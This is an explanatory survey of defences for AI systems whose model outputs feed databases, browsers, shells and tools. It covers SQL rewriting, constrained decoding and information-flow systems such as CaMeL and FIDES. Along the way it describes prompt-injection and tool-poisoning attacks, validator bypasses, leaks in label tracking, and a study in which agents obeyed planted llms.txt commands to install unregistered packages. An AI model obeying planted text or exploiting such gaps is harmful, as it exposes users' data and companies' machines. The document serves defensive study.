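Automatic classification can also introduce errors. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compares a language model's classifications of ten incident reports with the consensus of human experts, partly to find out which categories the model has difficulty with. Even if the model agreed with the experts on nine of the ten reports, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. MIT presents the pilot as groundwork for a larger study. OWASP's classifiers had to sort more than 6,000 records into categories that overlap by design, so comparing their results with human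 classifications would show how far to trust the quarter of the ranking that depends on them.

### Scans of applications and tool servers

A scan examines the software itself instead of reports, so it can find flaws that nobody has exploited or announced. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Their tool traced paths through the source code of frameworks such as LangChain, from functions that accept a user's request to functions that execute code. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. They then tested 51 applications that such flaws might affect and successfully attacked 17, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection.

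The one-third figure does not estimate the share of all applications at risk, because the researchers had selected applications that looked vulnerable. Pedro and colleagues' attacks on a chatbot that wrote SQL are even less useful for estimating a general rate, because the site they targeted was built for the experiment.

Both studies describe an early generation of products. LangChain has since replaced the interpreter that ran generated arithmetic programs, and the models are different. A positive result also means something different now. In 2023, a path from a user's request to code execution was usually a mistake. Coding agents now run commands as their main function, so a scanner that looks only for such a path would flag all of them. A useful scanner would have to test whether the approval check and the sandbox restrict what the agent can run, and the failures at Anthropic and Google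 show how much that can depend on details.

More recent scans examine the tools that models call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 1,899 open-source servers using a general code analyser and a scanner designed for MCP. The general analyser found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers. The MCP scanner reported tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hostile instructions for the model, in 5.5% of the servers the researchers ran it on.

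These results concern messages sent in opposite directions. A model sends requests to the server, whose code may handle them unsafely, and the server sends tool descriptions and results back to the model. An orchestrator that connects to an outside server can validate messages in both directions at its own end, but it usually cannot repair the server's code. If a service connects to ten independently chosen servers, each with a 7.2% chance of having a vulnerability, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 53% (1 − 0.928¹⁰ ≈ 0.53). The actual chance depends on which servers it picks, since popular ones may receive more careful review than the average public project.

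### Package names that nobody has registered

Programmers usually rely on packages, ready-made code that anyone can publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it also names the packages the program needs, and sometimes no such package exists. An attacker can register the missing name and wait for someone to install it. The made-up name is misinformation in OWASP's sense, but the harm occurs when an installer, the sink, downloads and runs the attacker's package.

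Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the recommended packages with those in the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples included 205,474 different names of nonexistent packages.

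The researchers also repeated each prompt that had produced an invented name ten times. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time. This repetition helps attackers, because registering a name is worthwhile only if a model is likely to suggest it again. The models in the study are now old, and current ones may invent names less often. The measured rate of invented names is lower than the true rate, because the test would have counted an invented name as a real package if an attacker had already registered it.

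A model can also copy a bad name from a source it has reason to trust. Many companies publish files called llms.txt and llms-full.txt, which explain a website's contents to AI agents. In August 2026, Mondo reported that security researchers in Israel had examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 of these files, and 120 of them (about 1.5%) contained potentially dangerous instructions. Those 120 files held 227 commands that would install packages nobody had registered or contact domains nobody owned.

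The researchers then tested whether agents would follow these instructions. They registered several of the unclaimed package names and published harmless code that only sent a signal to their server when it ran. The first signal arrived within an hour, from inside a Fortune 500 company. Several dozen followed from other systems, including some at other Fortune 500 companies and at start-ups. The researchers examined the processes that had started the installations and identified Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the agents responsible.

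In one case, an attacker had already exploited a command to install an unregistered package, which appeared in a file on the site of Clerk, a login software company. The attacker registered the package name and used it to distribute malware. Clerk later fixed the problem, and Mondo says it is unknown whether the malware infected anyone.

This is stronger evidence of real exposure than a scan or a laboratory test, because code ran on companies' own machines. The handoff is also hard to monitor. The file comes from the company's own domain, and the installation looks like a developer using an ordinary tool and registry to fetch a package. A check that the package exists blocks the installation only until someone registers the name.

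The study does not give the rate at which agents make this mistake. The several dozen signals could have come from a hundred agents that read the files or from a hundred thousand, and an agent that noticed the problem and stopped would have sent no signal. The 1.5% is a share of files at large companies, which probably maintain their documentation better than most companies do. The researchers also warn that the problem extends beyond these two file types, since agents read many other documents from partners and suppliers.

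### How each method distorts the picture

A vote measures what practitioners worry about, and they learn what to worry about partly from conference talks, vendors and the news. Companies that sell AI security products sponsor the OWASP project, and some of their staff contribute to it. The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom although it ranked near the top in the record. Part of the difference may come from who votes, since security specialists have little professional reason to deal with a wrong answer that involves no attacker, even when another system acts on it.

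Combining votes with incidents does not remove a bias that both share. A widely reported attack makes practitioners more concerned and encourages other researchers to look for and publish similar flaws, which adds to the record. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says that the vote and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency and that this "tells enterprises where to start". The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two sources were independent. A failure that attracts little attention, such as a database query that returns too many rows, can rank low on both.

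Scans avoid the influence of publicity but depend on the scanner's errors. If a share p of servers is truly vulnerable, then

share flagged = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p).

If a scanner with a recall of 80% flags 7.2% of servers and never raises a false alarm, about 9% of servers are vulnerable. If its false positive rate is instead 5%, only about 3% are vulnerable, and most of the flagged servers are safe. Researchers can narrow the range by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged servers by hand. Even then, a scan of public code doesn't cover private servers, and it counts an abandoned hobby project the same as a server that thousands of companies use. It can also miss flaws that arise only when components interact, like those Meged found in coding agents.

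## Rule-based checks and what they can guarantee

The shop cannot tell from incident counts and scans whether its own handoffs are safe, but it can work out part of the answer in advance where a validator is rule-based. A rule-based check always returns the same result for the same output, so an engineer can read the rule and determine which outputs will never pass, whatever the model writes and whoever influenced it. This guarantee covers only what the rule states, and it holds only if the sink interprets the output as the validator does. Some of the attacks on Copilot and Claude Code succeeded because the sink and the validator interpreted the output differently.

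### Browsers and page templates

Correct encoding guarantees that text in the body of a page cannot start a script, but other positions on the page need other encodings. A quotation mark, for example, is harmless in a paragraph, but inside a tag it can end an attribute's value and let the rest of the text add new attributes.

Encoding also removes formatting that the shop may want, such as lists and bold type. To keep it, the shop can sanitise the reply instead, using software that converts the model's Markdown to HTML, parses the result and keeps only the permitted elements. Filtering after conversion leaves the sanitiser fewer forms to recognise, because an image becomes the same kind of HTML element however it was written in Markdown. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot's filter looked for links in the Markdown and missed one valid way of writing them.

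Neither measure depends on how a script got into the output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on DeepSeek's chat page in which the prompt contained only a disguised script. The model restored the script on request, and the page ran it with access to the user's login token. A filter on the prompt would have found no readable script, but encoding the reply would have made the page display the script as text instead of running it.

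Page templates need a different fix. A template is a page with gaps that a template engine fills with values. The fix is for the program to supply the model's output as a value, which the engine treats as text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite an agent that passed the output to the engine as the template itself. The engine then evaluated expressions in the output, which an attacker could use to run commands on the server.

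A page with no scripts can still leak data through an image's address, as happened with Copilot. OWASP recommends a strict content security policy, a list of approved sites that the browser enforces, but EchoLeak got around this kind of policy. The shop could adopt a stricter rule and never load an address that a model wrote. It would fetch product photographs from its own store by item number and show links as plain text. This rule stops automatic leaks, but an employee could still paste a hostile address into the browser.

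### Commands, web addresses and packages

A command shell interprets certain characters as instructions to combine or redirect commands. Software can prevent an argument from becoming a second command by starting one fixed program directly and passing each argument separately. The program may still do something dangerous with an argument it receives, as with the git option that Claude Code's checks treated as harmless. An allow-list therefore has to cover options and values as well as program names. Permission to run git is very broad, while permission to list the files in one folder, with no options from the model, gives an attacker few ways to cause harm.

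The validator should also parse each web address and compare its host and path with the approved list, because an approved name can appear elsewhere in a hostile address. It should repeat the check after each redirect. Even then, an approved site may forward requests, as the Teams service did, or display information that an attacker can read, as Hugging Face's download counters did. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend defences in the network as well as in the application. A firewall that keeps the server from reaching internal machines still works if the application misreads an address.

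Checking that a package name exists in the registry adds little, because installing an unregistered name would fail anyway and the check passes once an attacker has registered the name. A more useful rule is to allow only packages and versions that the orchestrator has already approved, verify that the downloaded file matches the approved one, and send any new name to a person, who still has to judge whether the package is trustworthy.

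Some products must run code that no allow-list can cover. A sandbox limits the damage such code can do by running it on a temporary machine with no secrets, no network connection, and limits on time and memory. The sandbox does not check whether the code is correct or free of vulnerabilities; scanners for whole programs do that. It also cannot make the code's results trustworthy. For example, Codex's sandbox let hostile instructions pass from one run to the next. Destroying the sandbox after each run would remove that path, as long as the orchestrator also treats anything it copies out as untrusted.

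### Schemas and constrained decoding

Models usually call tools by writing JSON, a text format that arranges data in named fields. A schema lists the permitted fields and the type of value each may hold. Schema validation compares the finished output with this list and rejects any mismatch. Suppose that model B can send emails and writes this tool call:

```json
{
  "tool": "send_email",
  "order_id": 4471,
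  "recipient": "returns@parcel-desk.example",
  "body": "The replacement will go to 12 Mill Lane."
}
```

The schema requires a known tool, a whole number, a well-formed email address and some text. The call meets every requirement, but the email address belongs to an attacker, who supplied it in a hostile email, and the message reveals where the customer lives. A stricter pattern for email addresses would not help, because the attacker's address is valid.

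The shop can fix this by removing the recipient field from the schema. Model B then supplies only the order number and the text, and ordinary software looks up the address on the customer's account. If the software also checks that the order belongs to the customer in the current conversation, B cannot change where the email goes, though the text can still be wrong or misleading.

Constrained decoding applies a similar rule while the model is writing. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose them. If L is the set of permitted outputs and w is the text so far, the permitted next tokens are

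M(w) = {t : some output in L begins with w followed by t}.

The end-of-text token becomes available only when w is itself a complete output in L.

*GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) applies this to SQL. In one example, a user may only read data, and only from the tables *employees*, *employees_public* and *orders*. After "select * from emplo", the model may continue with "yees" but not with "yer", because no permitted table begins with "employer". The model also cannot begin to write the name of the database's salaries table, or write a deletion command, because the grammar for this user includes neither. A prompt injection may make the model favour a forbidden token, but it cannot make the grammar allow that token.

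Arjmandi reports no bypass in 58 tests of forbidden names and no forbidden word in the outputs from 12 hostile prompts, but these are small tests of a system his own company built. The argument from the mask is stronger evidence, provided that the software implements the mask correctly. That condition matters because, on a real database with parentheses in a column name, the software reached a point within 100 generations where it permitted no token. Arjmandi then added a check for such names.

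Implementations of JSON schemas also differ. On a sample of 315 schemas, Arjmandi's engine did not process 79 and accepted invalid data in 68 cases, because it was designed to ignore some limits on values. Another engine, llguidance, did not process 62 schemas, accepted no invalid data and rejected valid data in three cases. XGrammar processed every schema, but it accepted invalid data in 37 cases and rejected valid data in 27. An orchestrator that uses constrained decoding should therefore still run an ordinary schema validator on the finished output.

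### Rules about columns

Some policies are harder to enforce during decoding. SQL normally names the columns before the tables they come from, and a query can give a table a temporary name. When the model writes a column name, the query may not yet show which table the column belongs to. Arjmandi proves that a left-to-right mask from an ordinary grammar can restrict commands and tables but cannot enforce separate column rules for each table. He checks columns after the query is complete.

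*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) nevertheless enforces column rules during decoding. Its results are compatible with Arjmandi's proof because the method supports only a basic part of SQL, stores each column under its table's name, and refuses a query if a column turns out not to belong to the tables the query uses. The policy also distinguishes between uses of a column, so a salary column, for instance, may appear inside an average but not on its own.

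On one benchmark, between 5% and 42% of the outputs from five models violated the policy when the prompt merely stated it. Asking the same model to check its own query left violations in 1% to 27% of outputs from the three open models. Constrained decoding reduced the rate to zero for all three. Letting the model retry up to three times after a violation brought the rate below 1% for every model, and an orchestrator could presumably eliminate the rest by blocking the final attempt if it also failed. The main advantage of constrained decoding was fewer refusals. With one of the models, it produced a permitted, working query for 89% of questions, compared with 50% for retries.

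Data can leak even when no query violates the policy. If the policy lets a user average salaries and filter by name, the user can ask for the average salary of everyone with one particular name, which may be a single person's salary. Miyamoto and colleagues also exclude attacks that combine the answers to several queries.

Both systems need access to the model's scores. An orchestrator that calls a model through an outside service can use constrained decoding only if the service offers it, but it can check the finished query whichever model it uses.

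### The customer's query, step by step

Parameterised queries would be the shop's simplest protection. The shop would write the order lookup once and let the model supply only the order number, which the database would always treat as a value. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output. But in the running example, model C writes the whole query, so the command itself is untrusted. Parameterising the values in that command would not stop it from retrieving more data than it should.

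Suppose that the hostile email asks for other customers' recent orders and that C writes this query:

```sql
SELECT order_id, item, delivered_on
FROM orders
ORDER BY delivered_on DESC
```

The shop can put it through five steps.

1. **Parse it.** Software turns the text into a syntax tree, which here contains a read command with three columns, one table and a sort order. It rejects text that does not parse and text that contains more than one statement.
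2. **Allow only reads.** The software checks that the command at the top of the tree is a read and that no other command is nested inside it. It compares commands with a short list of permitted ones instead of searching for dangerous words.
3. **Check tables, columns and functions.** The policy permits the orders table and these three columns, but not the column with staff notes. Functions need a list of their own, because some databases have functions that read files from the server.
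4. **Bind the customer's identity.** Software replaces the orders table with a smaller one that contains only the current customer's rows. The customer number comes from the login, and neither the email nor any model can set it.
5. **Run it under a read-only account.** The account can read only what the support service needs, and the database stops queries that run too long.

After the fourth step, the query looks like this:

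```sql
SELECT order_id, item, delivered_on
FROM (
  SELECT order_id, item, delivered_on
  FROM orders
  WHERE customer_id = :current_customer
) AS orders
ORDER BY delivered_on DESC
```

The email's sender now gets a list of their own orders. The same rewriting protects the shop when C omits the condition by mistake.

| Step | What it stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Broken SQL and additional statements | Any single valid statement, including a deletion |
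| Allow only reads | Changes, deletions and exports | A read of any table |
| Check tables, columns and functions | Staff notes, other tables and access to files | Every customer's orders |
| Bind the identity | Other customers' orders | A wrong or misleading query about the customer's own orders |
| Read-only account and limits | Writes that earlier steps missed, and very slow queries | The same wrong or misleading query |

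Pedro and colleagues proposed this kind of rewriting and built a parser that replaces every mention of a protected table with a nested query, so the rest of the query can select only from the rows that the nested query returns. *Schema-First Retrieval* (2026) similarly adds the required row filters after generation, and it denies any query that uses a table outside the user's permissions. *GROUND* (2026), which concerns business analytics for car dealers, instead requires the model to write the user's filter and checks that nothing has widened it. That check is harder to get right, because a model can include the correct condition and then add an alternative that makes it meaningless.

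The resulting guarantee covers every text q that model C could write. If k is the current customer, either the software blocks q or

rows that q reads ⊆ rows that belong to k.

This is a stronger claim than high recall, but it depends on k being correct. The sender's name on an email is easy to forge, so the shop needs a login or another reliable way to identify the customer. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes a system at the company PAR that combines cryptographically signed requests with data isolation in ordinary code, so the separation between customers does not rely on the model.

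### Why the database should enforce the limits too

The guarantee also fails if the validator and the database interpret the query differently. This has happened repeatedly in MCP servers that give models access to databases. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports that an attacker could bypass the read-only restriction in Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL and run any SQL statement. According to Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, a vendor's article, the server never checked whether a request contained more than one statement. Anthropic had withdrawn the server by the time Datadog published its findings, but the package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

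Attackers could also bypass the validator in Amazon's PostgreSQL server. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes how a crafted export statement could get past the server's read-only check and run commands on the machine that hosts the database. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-85787* attributes another flaw in the same component to an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. Such a list lets through any dangerous input its author overlooks, whereas an omission from a list of permitted commands only blocks a legitimate query.

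Draxlr also reports that an independent tester, Maximilian Hildebrand, found read-only bypasses in 14 database servers in July 2026. The number needs confirmation because the article is a second-hand account and gives a different date for Datadog's study than the study itself does. The broader pattern is better supported. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* records another server that failed to enforce its read-only mode, and Forkast describes a bypass in Postgres MCP Pro. Forkast argues that developers are treating parsers and allow-lists in intermediate software as if they were the database's own security boundaries.

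A restricted database account avoids the problem of two interpretations, because the database both enforces the limit and runs the query. AWS (2026) calls a dedicated account with minimal rights the "strongest control" for its server. HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* points out that permissions on tables and columns cannot limit customers to their own orders. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can restrict individual rows, which would let the shop enforce the fourth step inside the database. AWS warns that the most privileged accounts bypass these row restrictions.

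*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a system for analysing road-crash data with checks in both places. The system repeats the read-only check just before the query reaches the database and limits the running time and number of rows. Its checks reject malformed or forbidden queries but do not establish that a query expresses the user's question.

### What passes all five steps

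A query can satisfy every rule and still return the wrong result. In Arjmandi's largest test, 91.0% of the queries ran without constraints and 52.9% returned the right result. With constrained decoding and one round of repair, 94.5% ran and 55.2% were right. The model's syntax left little for the rules to improve, and most of the remaining errors were in the queries' meaning.

*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) notes that the user usually has no correct query to compare the model's output with, since they asked the model to write it. It proposes dividing a long query into blocks and checking each against its own small question. This could make escalation more useful, because a reviewer at the shop can judge "orders delivered in the last 30 days" more easily than a page of SQL.

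Hostile text in database rows also passes these checks. Pedro and colleagues repeated their seven attacks on a bookshop's chatbot with defences in place. Database permissions and query rewriting together stopped six. The seventh used text in a product review to change another user's answer, as the planted job record had. Neither defence blocked it because the query and the database's response were both legitimate.

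To catch this attack, the researchers added a second model that read the rows before the chatbot did. They considered it only a partial defence, because planted text could deceive the second model too. It also added about 0.4 seconds to each question, while rewriting a query took about 2 milliseconds. The test used a 2023 model. A newer one may resist the planted text more often, but the attack would still contain nothing that the two rules block.

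### The argument from SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns security professionals against treating the two attacks as versions of the same problem. The difference between the query and the rows is central to the argument.

In both SQL injection and prompt injection, someone supplies data that a system follows as an instruction. A parameterised query prevents this in a database whatever the value, but a model has no equivalent because, in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark some text as data, train the model to give it less weight or search it for attacks, but in each case they are trying to add a boundary that the model itself lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, as SQL injection does.

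He therefore describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges. He advises developers to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and to accept that some risk will remain. If that risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use of a language model. The shop can therefore have firm guarantees for the query and the reply, but not for the summary, the plan or the rows as long as they contain free text.

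The argument is persuasive about free text, but it oversimplifies the role of grammar. A grammar determines whether a query is valid, not whether the person behind it is entitled to the answer. The unrestricted query in the example is valid SQL, and the shop stopped it by checking the customer's identity, which came from outside the query. A grammar makes a guarantee possible, but someone still has to choose the right policy and implement it correctly. The failures in the PostgreSQL servers show that developers can get the checks wrong even when the sink has a published grammar.

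An orchestrator can also impose a grammar on messages handed to a model. Suppose model A may send model B only one of the six complaint categories from the earlier example, plus a yes or no for whether the customer wants a replacement. An email can then produce only 12 messages, and the shop can test what B does with each one. An attacker can still choose the worst of the 12, and the shop loses every detail that the categories leave out. An email saying that the cracked phone has cut someone's hand would reach B as an ordinary case of damage. David C's conclusion therefore applies more to what a handoff allows through than to the type of component that receives it.

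His claim also concerns current models, and he says only that a complete remedy may never exist. Researchers might build a model that keeps instructions and data in separate channels. To match a parameterised query, they would have to show that the separation holds for every input, which a lower attack success rate in tests would not establish.

A more practical objection is that the model is usually only a route to an ordinary sink, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found, so protecting sinks such as databases, browsers and shells would make many prompt injections harmless. David C's own account of SQL injection supports this: he says the attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, and became rare once better defaults and approaches had spread. Developers therefore need safe defaults as well as a remedy. But the planted review did its damage without any weakness in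 the database or the browser, and a hostile email that persuaded model B to approve a replacement it should refuse would do the same.

For those cases, David C endorses the principle that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A service that reads emails from strangers could then use only the tools that strangers may use. Singh and colleagues note that earlier surveys of web security generally assumed clear trust boundaries. In a chain of models, the boundary moves with the text. To apply the principle after the first handoff, the orchestrator needs a record of whose words influenced each output, which provenance labels are meant to provide.

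## Tracking where data came from, and what it costs

A provenance label is a tag that records where a piece of data came from. Information-flow control, a technique older than language models, uses these labels to limit what a system does with the data. Software labels each value when it enters the system and combines the labels when it makes a new value from old ones. At the sink, the system applies a policy based on the label and ignores the wording, so rephrasing a hostile email does not change the result.

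### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label lists everyone who could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label lists everyone who may read it. If a model or a program makes y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

influencers(y) = influencers(x₁) ∪ … ∪ influencers(xₙ)

readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ).

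When data is combined, anyone who could have influenced one input could have influenced the result, but only people allowed to read every input may read the result. A simpler version of this labeling marks each value as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. The output is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and secret if any input is secret. For a model, the cautious practice is to give its output the combined label of everything the model read.

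Suppose a customer, Ana, sends the shop the hostile email asking for other customers' orders, and the shop runs model C's query without restricting it to her orders. The query returns orders from Ana, Ben and Cara. Anyone may read the shop's instructions to its models, so those instructions do not shorten the list of readers.

| Value | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
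| Ana's email | Ana | Ana, staff |
| A's summary | Ana, shop | Ana, staff |
| B's instruction and C's query | Ana, shop | Ana, staff |
| The rows | Ana, Ben, Cara, shop | Staff |
| B's reply | Ana, Ben, Cara, shop | Staff |

The recipient of an outgoing reply must be on the list of readers. Ana is not, so the software blocks the reply without examining what B wrote. If the query had returned only her own orders, she would have stayed on the list and received her answer. Such a policy could also have stopped the coding agents that posted secrets in public comments, because it compares the source of the data with its destination.

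Policies about influence are harder to use. If the shop sends a replacement only when no outsider could have influenced the decision, it will never send one, because every request begins with a customer's email. Labels also become only stricter as data moves through the system, a problem known as label creep. Once B has read one email, everything it writes in that conversation is untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known systems of this kind, reduce the problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

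### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the email

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a pattern with two models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem before it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the system works:

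1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call and shows how data moves between them.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable, with a label for its sources and permitted readers.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter sends the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number.
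4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a shop employee asks the system to look up the order in Ana's email and draft a reply. Before any software opens the email, the planner writes a program with one lookup. Ana's extra sentence may make the quarantined model return the wrong order number, but it cannot add a second lookup. Whether the wrong number does any harm depends on the policy in step 4.

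Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. The system makes only tool calls that belong to a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select a branch already in the plan but can't create a new one. The property holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly. The shop would break the first condition if it gave the planner a customer's email as the request. It would instead have to write a fixed request or let an employee write one.

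CaMeL's designers argue for this property from the architecture but have not proved it for the whole system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two leaks in CaMeL's label tracking. In one, a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable secret when the program changes it, but an unchanged variable stays public and so reveals that the balance is high. The other leak is in the code outside the interpreter that retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. An attacker would still need the planner to write such a program, which is difficult when the planner never reads the attacker's text. But anyone whose orchestrator relies on CaMeL to keep secrets should not assume that the tracking is complete.

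### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. Its planner chooses one action at a time and receives the results it is allowed to see.

1. The software keeps a label for the whole conversation, which starts as trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns data, the software compares the label of each field with the conversation's label. If a field is more restricted, the planner sees only the name of a variable that holds it.
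3. The planner can pass that variable to another tool by name, and the software fills in the value.
4. The planner can also ask an isolated model a question about the variable and restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no.
5. If the planner opens a variable, the conversation takes on the variable's label.
6. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels of the call and its arguments.

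Model B could use this to check whether an email requests a replacement. The answer is untrusted, but it is a single bit, and the shop may accept one bit from a customer as grounds for opening a replacement request. The same policy can reject a free-text answer, which could contain new instructions.

The theorem for FIDES concerns a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the system's data that look identical to an attacker, who sees only public values, and let g be the combined effect of the steps that the system took. Then

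if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public values, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

The theorem guarantees that no secret is copied into a public place, but it does not cover what an attacker learns from the system's choice of steps. If B contacts the courier only about customers whom staff have marked as high spenders, the courier can work out who they are from the contact alone. The theorem also does not cover timing or the length of network messages. The proof assumes that labels are correct, that user messages and settings are trustworthy, and that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which deployed models often do not. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that covers the choice of steps, but it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the system has read a secret.

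### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers usually test both systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four simulated settings: an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. The benchmark places hostile instructions where outside text normally appears, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code rather than a model judges the outcome by inspecting the final state, for instance to see whether money has moved. The two measures are attack success rate (the share of attacks that reach their goal) and utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes).

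Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed when no attack was present.

| | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES, because its planner could still open a variable and carry on. With policies, no attack succeeded against either agent, although AgentDojo's checks counted a few harmless outcomes as successes. The policies therefore provided the security, and hiding data let FIDES complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked.

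The zero depends on unusually good labels. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which meant that no attack could arrive through a field marked as trusted. An orchestrator has to label its fields without knowing where the next attack will appear.

CaMeL's results vary more between studies. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller, whose company works on AI security, cite a completion rate of 67% from the original research. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code to run all of AgentDojo and found that none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the competing system. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the bank tasks with two newer models. It completed 67% and 71% of them with its policies off, and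 37.5% with either model with the policies on. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with policies on.

Better models should recover some of the lost tasks but probably not all. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made incorrect or unnecessary tool calls. FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with the stronger model o1. The policies cause the rest of the loss. Several bank tasks tell the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specifies, which a policy against untrusted payments forbids. A more capable planner can't complete such a task without breaking the policy, and the identical 37.5% for both newer models fits this explanation.

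Newer models also make AgentDojo less informative. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that none of the attacks it selected from the original cases succeeded against an agent with a recent model, even without a defence. On new cases generated for the paper, the attack success rate was 17.5% without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. With PromptArmor, which searches for injected instructions and removes them, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and 90% of tasks were completed. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between the two defences may be only two attacks. On these figures, PromptArmor looks like the better choice for a low-risk product. For payments, CaMeL may be the better choice despite completing fewer tasks, because an attacker who finds one case that PromptArmor misses can repeat it.

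### Tokens and time

CaMeL needs a long program for each task and extra calls to the quarantined model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL took 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 with Llama 3.3, and that CaMeL and a similar defence were ten to a hundred times slower than running without a defence. Both papers propose competing defences, so their researchers had less reason to tune CaMeL than their own systems.

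The cost depends on the kind of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer, where the plan must anticipate whatever might appear on the screen. Seventeen tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL, and the planner used most of the tokens. Adding a consistency check raised the cost to $11.57. FIDES used far more tokens than CaMeL in this setting, but Costa and colleagues had not optimised it for efficiency. They suggest letting the planner ask the isolated model several questions at once.

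*CapLite* (2026) shows that at least some of the overhead is avoidable. In tests with 15 small models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and CapLite let through none. CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens. However, it still completed only about 29% of tasks under attack. Three other defences completed 35% to 41% but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

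### Getting useful work past the policies

Labels that only become stricter will eventually block something the orchestrator needs to do, so a practical system needs a controlled way to relax them. Garby and colleagues let the planner endorse particular data, but it must declare that an untrusted value may go to a sensitive tool before the system reads any outside text. On the bank tasks, their agent, Randori, completed 75% with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. Without endorsement, completion rates were about 10 to 12 percentage points lower for the two models they retested. The confidence intervals are wide because there are only 16 tasks, each run three times.

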